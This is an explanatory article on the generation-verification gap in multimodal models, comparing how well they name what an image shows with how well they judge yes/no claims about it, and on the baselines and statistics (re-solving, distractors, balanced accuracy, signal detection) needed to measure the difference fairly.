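# The generation-verification gap in multimodal models that check claims about images

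## What are generation and verification when the question is about an image?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Many papers call it a vision-language model, or VLM. Suppose someone gives such a model a photograph of a large seabird with a white body and dark wings. They can ask about the species in at least three ways. They can ask an open question ("What species is this?"), offer a short list ("Is this a black-footed albatross, a Laysan albatross or a sooty albatross?"), or name one species and ask for yes or no ("Is this a Laysan albatross?"). The same model may get the first question wrong and the last one right for the same photograph.

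The model acts as a generator when it answers the first two questions, because it produces an answer. It is also a classifier, because that answer is one class label, whether it picks the label from a list or names the bird freely. The model acts as a verifier when it answers the yes/no question, because it accepts or rejects a claim, which is a proposed statement about an image that is true or false. The generation-verification gap is how much better a model verifies than it generates on the same questions. The model itself is the same in both roles, and only the wording of the question determines which role it takes.

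Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the albatrosses as an example in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*. Their benchmark, FG-BMK, has 1.01 million questions about 0.28 million images and includes all three formats, which they call short-answer, multiple-choice and true/false. They describe the true/false format as "semantic verification". For this photograph, the templates in an earlier version of the paper (2025) would produce a question such as "Is the species of the bird Laysan albatross? Answer with yes or no."

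Testing a verifier requires false claims as well as true ones, and the wrong answer used in a false claim is called the distractor. In one of their tasks, Yu and colleagues ask two questions about each photograph, one with the true label and one with a distractor from the same broader group, such as another bird when the photograph shows a bird. A false claim is much easier to reject when its distractor is implausible. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example of a claim about the capital of France, where a model can dismiss "Banana" far more easily than "London".

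Multiple choice falls somewhere between an open question and a single claim. The model still has to produce a label, but it can do so by comparing the options and dropping the unlikely ones, which neither of the other formats allows. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, call naming with a list "closed-world" and naming without one "open-world". The list of a thousand class names from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, was too long for the input of most of the public models they tested.

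Scoring also differs. Both groups count a free answer as correct if it contains the reference label, so a model that answers "albatross" when the reference is "Laysan albatross" scores zero even though its answer is true. Such failures are common. The models in *Finer* (2024) classified images well as "birds" or "owls" but did much worse on finer categories of the same images. Verification avoids this problem because the claim fixes the level of detail in advance. Some of the difference between a model's two scores may therefore reflect how specific its answers are rather than what it can make out in the image.

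### How a multimodal model produces an answer

The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides these models into an image encoder, a language model and a connector that joins the two. A typical encoder cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers). Further layers mix information between the vectors, so that each represents its own square in the context of the whole image.

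The connector converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for text. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, the connector is a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one "visual token" (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels, cut into 16-pixel squares, would give 1,024 patches and, after merging, 256 visual tokens. In the closely related Qwen2.5-VL, the vectors then enter the language model's context alongside the words of the question, "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

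The order of training affects what such a model can name. The Qwen team starts with a finished language model and a finished encoder, first trains only the connector on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar data, and then trains all the parts together. Whatever the language model learned about albatrosses from text was therefore in place before it received any picture of one. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, distinguish this adapter design from "native" models, which learn from images and text together from the start, and from models that process the image through separate attention layers.

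The language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For an image $I$, a question $q$ and an answer made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid I,q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},I,q).$$

To name the bird, the model has to give the right token a high enough probability at every step, against its entire vocabulary. Suppose it gives 0.5 to the correct opening of "Laysan albatross" and 0.9 to the correct continuation. The full name then has a probability of 0.45, and the rest is spread over "gull", "seabird", "black-footed albatross" and everything else. In the yes/no question, the name is already part of $q$, and a model that answers directly only has to give the correct answer, "yes" or "no", a higher probability than the other. Davidson and colleagues regard this difference as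 one plausible reason why language models do better at verification, since a choice between two tokens leaves less room for errors to build up. The difference is smaller for models that write out their reasoning first, because their yes or no also comes at the end of a long generated text.

A specific question may also make a model rely less on habit. In an example from *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5's detailed description of a picture included a clock on the wall that was not there. When asked "Is there a clock in the image?", the same model correctly answered no. The paper's explanation is that open-ended description leaves more room for phrases that usually go together, while a question about one object ties the answer more closely to the picture.

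### Which way the gap runs

Throughout, a positive gap means that verification is the better ability:

$$\text{gap} = \text{verification performance} - \text{generation performance}.$$

Raw accuracy percentages for generation and verification are not directly comparable, because random guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right but almost no species names.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use the same sign but measure something slightly different. They sample many answers from a model, score each with a verifier, and keep or give more weight to the answers with high scores. If $J(f)$ is the average quality of the answers from generator $f$, and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ stands for the same answers after verifier $g$ has reweighted them, then

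$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f).$$

Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct before a verifier filters them, and 60% of the remaining answers are correct. The gap is then ten percentage points. A verifier that cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones would produce a gap of about zero, and one that keeps wrong answers more often than correct ones would produce a negative gap.

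Some papers use the phrase in the opposite sense. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap as the share of questions for which at least one of $K$ sampled answers is correct, minus the share for which the verifier picks a correct one. If at least one sample is correct for 80% of questions and the verifier picks a correct one for 65%, the gap is 15 points. A perfect verifier brings it to zero. A better verifier therefore shrinks this gap but widens the one Song and colleagues define, so readers who see the phrase in an abstract have to check which meaning it has.

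The confusion extends to work on images. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for a multimodal model to choose among several sampled answers, majority vote and best-of-N, in which a verifier, here the model itself, picks one of N answers. Majority vote generally did better in models trained by reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues describe a generation-verification gap that is present in multimodal models and absent in text-only ones, and they use the term to mean that verification lags behind generation.

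*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models generate better than they understand when compared with people: at equal skill in generating, a model should understand less than a person would. In its image tests, "generation" means making pictures with Midjourney, whereas here it means producing words about a picture. Accuracy at generating in those tests was lower than accuracy at selecting the right picture from a set.

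### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Davidson and colleagues argue that researchers use one name for at least three phenomena. One of these, the factual gap, is between recall and recognition. A model may fail on "What is the capital of France?" and succeed on "Is Paris the capital of France?", much as a person may recognise a name on a list but be unable to recall it. Experimenters can score both abilities objectively and, in principle, trace both to particular training texts.

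The computational gap arises where finding a solution takes more work than checking one. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an equation, which may take several steps to solve, although a proposed solution can be checked by substituting it. The outcome here is also either right or wrong, but the skill seems to draw on training examples so scattered that it is hard to trace. The aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising the quality of Shakespeare's prose and being able to write it. Language models can likewise prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it, and no objective measure settles whether the preference is correct.

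### Where naming an object falls

Davidson and colleagues worked with text, and with facts that take a single step to recall, so their scheme leaves open how to classify an image label. "This is a Laysan albatross" seems factual, because a model must have learned the link between the name and the bird's appearance, and it cannot reason its way to the word "Laysan" if training never supplied it. But the model must also perceive the bird in the photograph before it can recall the species, whereas it can recall the capital of France from the question alone.

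Checking a species name against an image doesn't offer the shortcut that checking a solution to an equation does, where substituting a number is a different and easier operation than solving. Jin and colleagues write that a species name gives the verifier a hypothesis but not necessarily the visual evidence needed to test it. The verifier may have to extract the same details from the same pixels as the classifier did. Naming a species is therefore most like a factual task, but it first requires perception, and a positive generation-verification gap on text doesn't show that the gap holds for that step.

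Venhoff and colleagues showed that a multimodal model can recognise what an image shows and still fail to recall facts about it. They studied "two-hop" questions, such as "Who invented the entity shown in the image?", which require a model to recognise the entity and then recall a fact about it. They excluded every case in which the model misidentified the entity, then compared its remaining answers with those of the text-only language model on which it was built. Eleven of 14 multimodal models did worse than their text-only counterparts. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% correctly, against 30% for its counterpart. In the weaker models that they examined closely, the entity's identity formed only in the middle-to-late layers, too late for use by the early layers that retrieve facts about a subject named in text.

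Missing knowledge can matter more than this bottleneck. In *GraphSeer* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B named the depicted entity for 35% and 47% of the queries on two benchmarks, but from the photograph it answered only 6% and 11% of the questions about that entity. Adding the name to the question raised those figures to only 8% and 14%, so the model was evidently missing mainly the facts themselves.

This suggests that verification may have an advantage, though neither paper tested it. Because a claim gives the species name as text, it could trigger what the language model has learned from reading about the species, for instance that a black-footed albatross is dark nearly all over while a Laysan has a white head and belly. The model could then compare that description with the picture. Whether this helps should depend on why the classifier failed. Yu and colleagues separate three sources of failure: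 visual features that do not distinguish the categories, a weak link from features to concepts, and a lack of knowledge about the category. If the encoder's output is nearly the same for both albatrosses, the claim does not restore the lost detail. If the model never learned what a Laysan albatross looks like, the name does not help. The claim is more likely to help a model that has the visual information and some knowledge of the species but does not connect the two unaided. Such cases are plausible, since Zhang and colleagues found class information inside models that failed to put it into their answers.

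### Why the difference matters

Developers already use models as verifiers, for example to grade other models. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), GPT-4o turns a multimodal model's explanation of its answer into checking questions and then answers them from the image. Three expert annotators reviewed a sample with 210 such questions and judged 95.0% of GPT-4o's answers correct. This high accuracy is for questions that the annotators could settle from the image, and it may not carry over to claims that require telling one albatross from another.

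Models also check training data. The Qwen team used a model to screen web documents, and filtered its images of animals, plants, landmarks and other entities to remove noise and mismatches between picture and text. It also had Qwen2.5-VL refine the labels for 30 million images of text, with no human annotation. The next model is then trained on any errors that these steps miss.

The third use is self-checking, where the outcome depends on the sign of the gap. Song and colleagues summarise most self-improvement methods as a loop in which a model samples answers, verifies them itself and then trains on the ones it accepted. In their analysis, the gain from one round is at least the gap minus any loss from the training step, so a gap of zero does not guarantee any gain.

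In all these uses, a verifier is useful for the questions that the same model would get wrong as a generator. If the model can judge claims only about birds it can already name, asking it for the species and comparing its answer with the claim would work just as well. This procedure is called re-solving. If the model accepts its own wrong answer, the check does harm. Jin and colleagues point out that in a system that feeds verdicts back to the model, a single visual mistake can become a lasting signal that the answer was right.

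## How can a poor classifier look like a good verifier?

A verifier that re-solves, meaning that it names the image itself and compares the claim with its own answer, has no ability that the classifier lacks. Yet a model that names 40% of images correctly can score 67% as a verifier this way, because even a wrong name leads it to reject most false claims. The results below are calculated for a hypothetical model under stated assumptions, not measured.

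### The re-solving baseline

Suppose a model chooses from $K$ classes, is right on a share $a$ of the images, and always gives the same answer to the same image. An experimenter makes two claims about each image, one with the true label and one with a distractor drawn at random from the other $K-1$ labels. The re-solver accepts the true claim whenever the classifier is right. It accepts the false claim only when the classifier is wrong and the distractor happens to be the same wrong label. If $t$ is the share of true claims it accepts and $f$ the share of false claims it accepts (the false acceptance rate), then

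$$t=a,\qquad f=\frac{1-a}{K-1}.$$

With $a=0.4$ and $K=10$, the re-solver accepts 40% of the true claims and 6.7% of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of true claims accepted (40%) and the share of false claims rejected (93.3%), is 66.7%. The re-solver can earn much of this score without identifying the species. For example, a model that mistakes a Laysan albatross for a gull will still correctly reject "This is a sooty albatross".

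A longer list of classes makes the re-solver look slightly better. If the model still names 40% of the images correctly with 200 classes, its balanced accuracy as a verifier is 69.8%, because a random distractor almost never matches the model's wrong answer. Even if the re-solver rejects every false claim, it accepts only a share $a$ of the true ones, so its score can't exceed $(1+a)/2$, or 70% here.

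We can quickly check published results against this limit. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 about the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the correct score for 50% of the games, accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 84%, above the 75% limit for re-solving, so it was doing more than recalling one score and comparing it with the claim.

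The check depends on measuring $a$ accurately. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-OneVision on 31,250 ImageNet photographs. The model scored 43% when it had to pick from a list of all 1,000 class names and any answer outside the list counted as wrong. It scored 62% when it named the object freely and the experimenters matched its answer to the class name closest in meaning. A re-solver's limit would be 72% if $a$ is 43% and 81% if $a$ is 62%, so a verifier score of 76% would suggest extra skill only with the first measurement.

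### Chance levels in different formats

Part of the difference between 40% and 66.7% comes from the higher chance level of yes/no questions. One can put the formats on a common scale by asking how far a score has moved from chance towards perfection:

$$\text{rescaled score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}.$$

The same imaginary model could also take a four-option test with three random distractors. It picks its own answer if that is among the options and guesses otherwise. Its own answer is right on 40% of the images. On the other 60%, its wrong answer is missing from the options two-thirds of the time, and it then guesses correctly a quarter of the time. These guesses add ten percentage points, for a total of 50%.

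| Format | Chance | Score of the re-solving model | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one of ten classes | 10% | 40% | 0.33 |
| Choose among four options | 25% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Accept or reject one claim | 50% | 66.7% | 0.33 |

The rescaled scores are equal for any $a$ and $K$, as long as the distractors are random. A researcher who compares the raw percentages would report a 27-point gap that disappears after rescaling.

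The 50% chance level for yes/no claims applies to balanced accuracy. Plain accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are true. If the experimenter asks about all ten classes for every image, only 10% of the claims are true, and a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, compared with 88% for the re-solver. Davidson and colleagues correct for the base rate by subtracting the score of a model that always gives the more common answer.

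### How the choice of distractor changes the score

Rescaling does not help when the distractors resemble the model's mistakes. Suppose whenever the model misidentifies a species, its answer is one of three lookalikes, and the experimenter draws the distractor from the same three. The distractor then matches the model's wrong answer one time in three, and the re-solver's balanced accuracy falls to 60%. Suppose instead the experimenter uses the model's wrong answer as the distractor on every image it misidentified, and any wrong label on the others. The re-solver then accepts 60% of the false claims, and its balanced accuracy drops to 40%, below chance.

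| Source of the claims | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random distractor, 200 classes | 40% | 0.3% | 69.8% |
| Random distractor, ten classes | 40% | 6.7% | 66.7% |
| Distractor from three lookalikes | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Distractor is the model's own wrong answer wherever it has one | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Every claim is the model's own answer | 100% | 100% | 50% |

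In the last row, the model checks its own claims. It makes one claim per image and, because its answer is repeatable, accepts that claim every time, so its verdicts carry no information. The classifier is equally good in every row, and only the claims differ.

Kisel and colleagues measured the effect of distractors on real models in the four-option format. They used 625 photographs, one per class, and chose the wrong options in three ways: at random, by similarity of the class names, and from the mistakes of EVA-02, a conventional image classifier. GPT-4o scored 99.6% with random options, 95.9% with similar names and 90.7% with the classes that EVA-02 confuses. LLaVA-OneVision scored 99.3%, 88.6% and 79.9%, according to the supplement to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. Similar names were a weaker test than EVA-02's mistakes because objects with similar names do not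 always look alike. The nearest names to "lens cap" were "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", none of which looks much like a lens cap.

Hard distractors carry their own risk, because they may be true. In 38% of the photographs that Kisel and colleagues relabelled, annotators found objects from more than one class. A model that accepts "sunglasses" for a photograph labelled "T-shirt" may be right. Kisel and colleagues excluded from each image's distractors every label their annotators had given it, but a test that relies on ImageNet's single original label can't exclude the other correct labels this way.

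Claims written by another model can also resemble the verifier's own mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models check each other's answers to text problems in logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Models accepted each other's wrong answers more often when their solutions were more alike. This could be because the verifier re-solves the problem and similar models tend to make the same mistakes, or because it favors familiar reasoning. Lu and colleagues also found that models that were better at solving problems were generally more accurate at checking them, and they argue that checking an answer to a knowledge question takes "essentially the same knowledge" as answering it.

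### Images that the classifier gets wrong

Testing the verifier only on images that the classifier missed removes the credit for images it could already name. On these images the re-solver never accepts the true label, because its own answer is always something else. It accepts a random distractor once in $K-1$ times. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{K-1}\right),$$

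or 44.4% for ten classes. A model that flips a coin gets 50%. A verifier that scores above 50% on missed images thus has information about them that its top answer hides.

This conclusion depends on the answers being repeatable. Suppose a model samples its answers and names the correct bird on 40% of tries for every photograph. An experimenter asks for the species once, then asks yes/no questions about the images the model got wrong. If the model re-solves the image for each question, it again gets 40% of these images right, and it scores 66.7% on birds it supposedly cannot name. The experimenter can avoid this by always taking the most probable answer, or by asking several times and keeping only the images that the model misses every time. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which is meant to make the model choose the most probable token at every step, does not always make its answers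 repeatable. Kisel and colleagues ran GPT-4o 31 times at temperature zero and its accuracy still varied a little, while three open models gave the same answers on every run.

Selecting images that the classifier missed also reveals information, because the model's top answer is always false on them. With ten classes, a verifier that rejected its own top answer and accepted every other label would score 55.6% on these images. It would score zero on the images that the classifier gets right, so an experimenter can detect this strategy by reporting both sets. A verifier that is at least as likely to accept its own top answer as any other label cannot score above 50% on the missed images without further information.

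Psychologists have used a similar test on people. In an experiment described in *Contrast discrimination*, observers chose which of four time intervals had contained a faint visual target, then made a second choice. The second choices were correct more often than chance. *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory* reports the same result for touch, with six people and three alternatives. Of 932 second choices, 536 were correct, while guessing between the two remaining options would have given 466. People whose first choice was wrong had still sensed something of the stimulus.

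LLaVA-OneVision's scores on the 625 photographs suggest hidden information of this kind. It picked the right label from the full list for 43% of them, but scored 99% on the test with four random options. It would have scored about 57% on that test if it had used only its answer from the full list and guessed when that answer was missing. Some of its failures on the full list were a matter of format, because 168 of its answers were not on the list. Even if all of these had been correct, the expected score on the four-option test would be only 77%. However, the hidden information may be coarse, since the model only has to recognise a bird to choose between an albatross, a spoon, a bridge and a violin.

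### A stricter baseline

A model may verify a claim using information that its answer as a classifier didn't show. This doesn't demonstrate a separate skill at verification, because the model may have had the same information when classifying. Suppose that when asked to name the bird, the model gives "black-footed albatross" a probability of 0.45, "Laysan albatross" 0.40 and everything else 0.15. It answers "black-footed albatross" and is wrong. If it later accepts the claim "This is a Laysan albatross", it may be relying only on its second choice from the classification task.

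A variant of the re-solver accepts a claim if the label is among the classifier's top two answers. If the right label comes second on half of the missed images, this variant scores 66.7% on the missed images and 77.8% on all images, with ten classes and random distractors. It beats both the 50% mark and the 70% limit for a re-solver with a single answer, although it uses only the classifier's own ranking.

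A fairer comparison therefore uses the probability that the classifier gave to the claimed label. The experimenter asks the model to name the object, records the probability of the label in the claim, and accepts the claim if that probability exceeds a threshold chosen on other images. If the model does better than this method when it answers the yes/no question directly, seeing the name in the question has helped it. Kisel and colleagues note that scoring all 1,000 ImageNet class names in this way takes 1,000 times as long as letting the model answer, but a test with one true and one false claim per image requires scoring only two names. The experimenter also has to adjust for name length, since long names tend to get lower probabilities.

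### Turning a verifier into a classifier

We can also ask how good a classifier a verifier would make. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can serve as a generator if we propose candidates and test each one, so the difference between the two is how much search they need. An image with ten possible labels takes only ten questions, but a verifier that makes mistakes will accept several labels.

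Suppose the experimenter asks about every class and picks at random among the labels that the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts the true label with probability $t$ and each wrong label with probability $f$, and its errors are independent. If it accepts the true label along with $N$ wrong ones, the random pick is right with probability $1/(N+1)$. Averaged over the possible values of $N$, the accuracy is

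$$t\cdot\frac{1-(1-f)^K}{Kf}.$$

With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, the verifier's balanced accuracy is 90%. The classifier built from it is right 58.6% of the time with ten classes but 4.5% with 200, because with 200 classes the verifier accepts about 20 wrong labels for each image. To keep the classifier at 58.6% with 200 classes, the verifier would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.5%. The 90% and 4.5% scores come from the same judgments, so the difference between them does not show whether verification is the better skill.

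Researchers who identify people by face, fingerprint or iris have long known of this problem. In *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, Daugman considers a system that wrongly accepts one impostor in 1,000. If its errors are independent, a search for someone who is not in the database produces at least one false match 18% of the time with 200 people on file and 86% of the time with 2,000.

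### Correlated errors and graded scores

The basketball example rests on the same assumption of independence. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people who propose different final scores, one of them correct, and ask GPT 5.4 about both. They multiply the model's separate rates for the two scores and calculate that it accepts only the correct score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4%, both 10% and neither 17.6%. The true figures could differ if the model tends to reject the correct score in the same games where it accepts the wrong one.

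Correlated errors can change the result a great deal when there are many classes. Suppose the earlier verifier, with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, makes all its false acceptances on one image in ten, perhaps because those photographs are blurred and it answers "yes" to everything. It rejects every wrong label on the other images. With 200 classes, the classifier built from it is right about 80% of the time, compared with 4.5% when the errors were independent.

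Errors can also cluster on particular labels. If the verifier accepts each of nine lookalikes 10% of the time and never accepts any of the other 190 wrong labels, the classifier's accuracy stays at 58.6% with 200 classes. Adding more albatross species to a list of birds would lower that accuracy, but adding cars and spoons would not. The verifier's balanced accuracy would be 94.8% in a test with random distractors and 90% in one with only the lookalikes.

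A plain yes or no also discards information. If the verifier gives each label a score, such as the probability of "yes", the experimenter can choose the label with the highest score and ties almost disappear. Bolle, Connell and colleagues (2006), in *The Relation Between the ROC Curve and the CMC*, derived the accuracy of this procedure for matching a person against $K$ records, one of which is the right one:

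$$\int g(x)\,[1-F(x)]^{K-1}\,dx.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the distribution of scores for the true match, and $F(x)$ is the share of wrong matches that score above $x$. The true match is chosen if all $K-1$ wrong ones score lower. Suppose the verifier above produces normally distributed scores for both true and wrong matches, with the same spread, and a single threshold gives $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$. Choosing the highest score is then right about 82% of the time with ten classes and 44% with 200, compared with 58.6% and 4.5% for yes/no answers.

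Measurements on faces show a similarly gradual decline. In *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019), the verifier's error rate did not change as the number of people on file grew from 1,000 to 10,000, but the system needed more facial features to keep ranking the right person first. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a study with up to 64,000 people in which accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of people grew by a fixed factor. A larger collection is more likely to contain a strong lookalike, so the best wrong match gets closer to the right one.

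Bolle and colleagues also assumed independent scores, and on their own data the formula's prediction was within about two percentage points of the measured accuracy. They suggest comparing predicted and measured accuracy whenever an identification system does more than sort its matcher's scores, to measure what the rest of the system adds. The same comparison would suit a multimodal model. If the model names fewer objects correctly than the formula predicts from its own graded yes/no scores, it verifies better than it classifies, and neither the number of classes nor the chance level can explain the difference.

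## How is verifier accuracy measured apart from classifier accuracy?

To compare classification with verification, a researcher needs the same model to name what each photograph shows and to judge whether a claim about that photograph is correct. If the photographs used for verification were easier, the model would look better at verification for that reason alone.

### From photograph to verdict

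The experimenter first asks the model to name the object and compares its answer with the reference label. Exact string matching would reject correct answers given as synonyms or full sentences. Jin and colleagues, who worked with questions about medical images, therefore used a language model to check whether each answer matched the reference. They gave it the question, the reference and the answer, but not the image or the verifier's verdict. An expert who had not seen its decisions agreed with 98 of 100 of them.

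The next step is to write a fixed set of claims, so that every verifier and every version of the prompt is tested on the same ones. Otherwise a higher score could come from easier claims.

The experimenter then gives the verifier each claim in a new conversation that contains only the image, the question and the claim. This excludes both the reference answer and the model's earlier answer. A model that can see it earlier answered "gull" might reject "Laysan albatross" to stay consistent. Two claims about the same image also need separate conversations, because a model that sees both can infer that only one is true, which turns the task into multiple choice.

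Some replies contain no clear verdict, and how the experimenter counts them can change the score. In one test by Jin and colleagues, five verifiers gave an explicit verdict on 332 of 400 attempts. Their score was 48.3% when missing verdicts counted as failures and 54.8% when those attempts were left out.

Finally, the experimenter sets the two results for each image side by side. Suppose a model names 400 of 1,000 birds correctly and then judges one true and one false claim about each bird:

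| Images | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 that the model named correctly | 380 | 360 | 345 |
| 600 that it misnamed | 300 | 480 | 230 |
| All 1,000 | 680 | 840 | 575 |

The model misnamed 230 birds but judged both claims about each one correctly. It named another 55 correctly but got at least one verdict wrong. The difference between 57.5% (both verdicts right) and 40% (correct name) depends only on these two groups. Using the same images for both tasks also reduces the standard error of the difference to about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for separate sets of 1,000 images.

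### Why each image needs a true and a false claim

*MME*, a 2023 benchmark for multimodal models, has two manually written questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". It reports the share of questions answered correctly and, as "accuracy+", the share of images with both answers correct. Guessing at random gets 50% on the first measure and 25% on the second, while always answering "yes" gets 50% and zero.

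The paired score is also useful for comparing verification with re-solving. A re-solver gets both verdicts right on exactly the images it names correctly, whatever the distractor, so it would score 40% in the example above. Guessing can still inflate the score. A model that judged both claims correctly for every bird it could name, and guessed at random on the rest, would score 55%. The score on the misnamed birds is therefore more informative. The model got both verdicts right on 230 of those 600 birds, or 38%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

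Pairing a true and a false claim with every photograph also prevents a verifier from scoring well by judging only how difficult the image is. Suppose the claims are instead the model's own answers, one per image. Half the photographs are sharp and half are blurred, and the model names 80% of the sharp ones and 20% of the blurred ones correctly. A verifier that accepts every claim about a sharp photograph and rejects every claim about a blurred one would then accept 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 80%, even though its decisions don't depend on what the claims say. With paired claims, its balanced accuracy would drop to 50%. The unpaired test is still useful for measuring whether the model can detect when its answers are likely to be wrong, but it doesn't establish whether the model can check a particular name.

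Paired verdicts also remove the need to assume that errors are independent. Davidson and colleagues made that assumption when they calculated the 70% for the basketball scores, but the two rates they used are consistent with any figure from 68% to 80%. Counting the games on which both verdicts were right would give the actual figure.

### False acceptance, false rejection and balanced accuracy

In the bird example, the verifier accepts 68% of the true claims ($t$) and 16% of the false ones ($f$, the false acceptance rate). Its false rejection rate, the share of true claims it rejects, is therefore 32%. Its balanced accuracy is 76% for all images, 92.5% for the birds the model named correctly, and 65% for those it misnamed. The base rate does not affect any of these figures, as long as the verifier treats the claims the same way.

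*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present in a photograph, and reports the share of "yes" answers alongside accuracy and other scores. When half the claims are true, as they are in POPE, accuracy and the share of "yes" answers are enough to recover the two rates:

$$t=\text{accuracy}+\text{yes share}-0.5,\qquad f=\text{yes share}-\text{accuracy}+0.5.$$

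If half the claims in a test set are true, a model with 70% accuracy that says yes 75% of the time must accept 95% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones. Accuracy alone would not show how rarely the model says no.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend this measure for choosing language models as judges. They start from Youden's $J$, a statistic from medical testing that equals $t-f$. Balanced accuracy is $(J+1)/2$, so the two always rank judges in the same order. Suppose the verifier in the bird example, whose $J$ is 0.52, checks the labels in two datasets, and the share of correct labels is ten percentage points higher in one than in the other. The shares of labels it accepts will differ by only about 5.2 points. A verifier with a higher $J$ would preserve more of the true difference.

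### Separating discrimination from a habit of saying yes

Balanced accuracy still depends on how readily a verifier answers yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study the perception of faint stimuli, separates this readiness from the ability to tell true claims from false ones. It assumes that each claim produces some evidence and that the observer answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. True claims produce more evidence on average, but some false claims produce more than some true ones. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) attributes both accepting false claims and rejecting true ones to random variation, which can push the evidence above or below the threshold.

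Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, the formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

$$d'=z(t)-z(f),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(t)+z(f)].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A positive $c$ means that the verifier leans towards no, and a negative $c$ that it leans towards yes. Three imaginary verifiers with the same sensitivity can have quite different scores:

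| Verifier | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | $d'$ | $c$ | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards no | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 | 73.9% |
| Neutral | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2 | 0 | 84.1% |
| Leans towards yes | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | −1 | 73.9% |

If a new prompt moved a verifier from the last row to the middle one, its balanced accuracy would rise by ten points, but it would be no better at telling true claims from false ones.

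In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 multimodal models whether two wildlife photographs showed the same individual animal. On randomly chosen pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a $d'$ of 0.66 and an accuracy of 55.9%. InternVL3.5-30B had a lower $d'$, 0.57, but a higher accuracy, 61.2%. A verifier with Qwen's sensitivity that favored neither answer would get about 63% right, so Qwen apparently lost several points by favoring one answer.

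The advantage in $d'$ depends on the assumed shape of the distributions. When a verifier almost always gives the same answer, a few verdicts can also change the estimate substantially. At a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, the formula gives infinity, so Rayeed and colleagues adjust the counts.

*Represented but misread* (2026) tested the theory's central assumption on language models that judged texts and found it approximately true. Attempts to change the models' bias mainly moved the criterion and left sensitivity roughly the same. The criterion depended on both the model and its prompt. When the prompt stated a base rate, the log-odds of the post-trained Gemma 3 4B shifted by 10.65 units with one wording and 5.61 with another, where one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A study that reports a verifier's tendency to say yes without giving the exact prompt therefore omits part of its cause.

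If the verifier gives each claim a score, the experimenter can vary the threshold instead of using the one implied by the model's yes or no. Plotting $t$ against $f$ for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. This area is 50% for guessing and about 92% for all three verifiers in the table, since they differ only in their thresholds.

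Song and colleagues obtained scores in two ways that would also work with images. They either took the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct" or asked the model for a rating from 1 to 10. Ratings can be too coarse for a detailed curve, because every model gave a rating of 10 most often.

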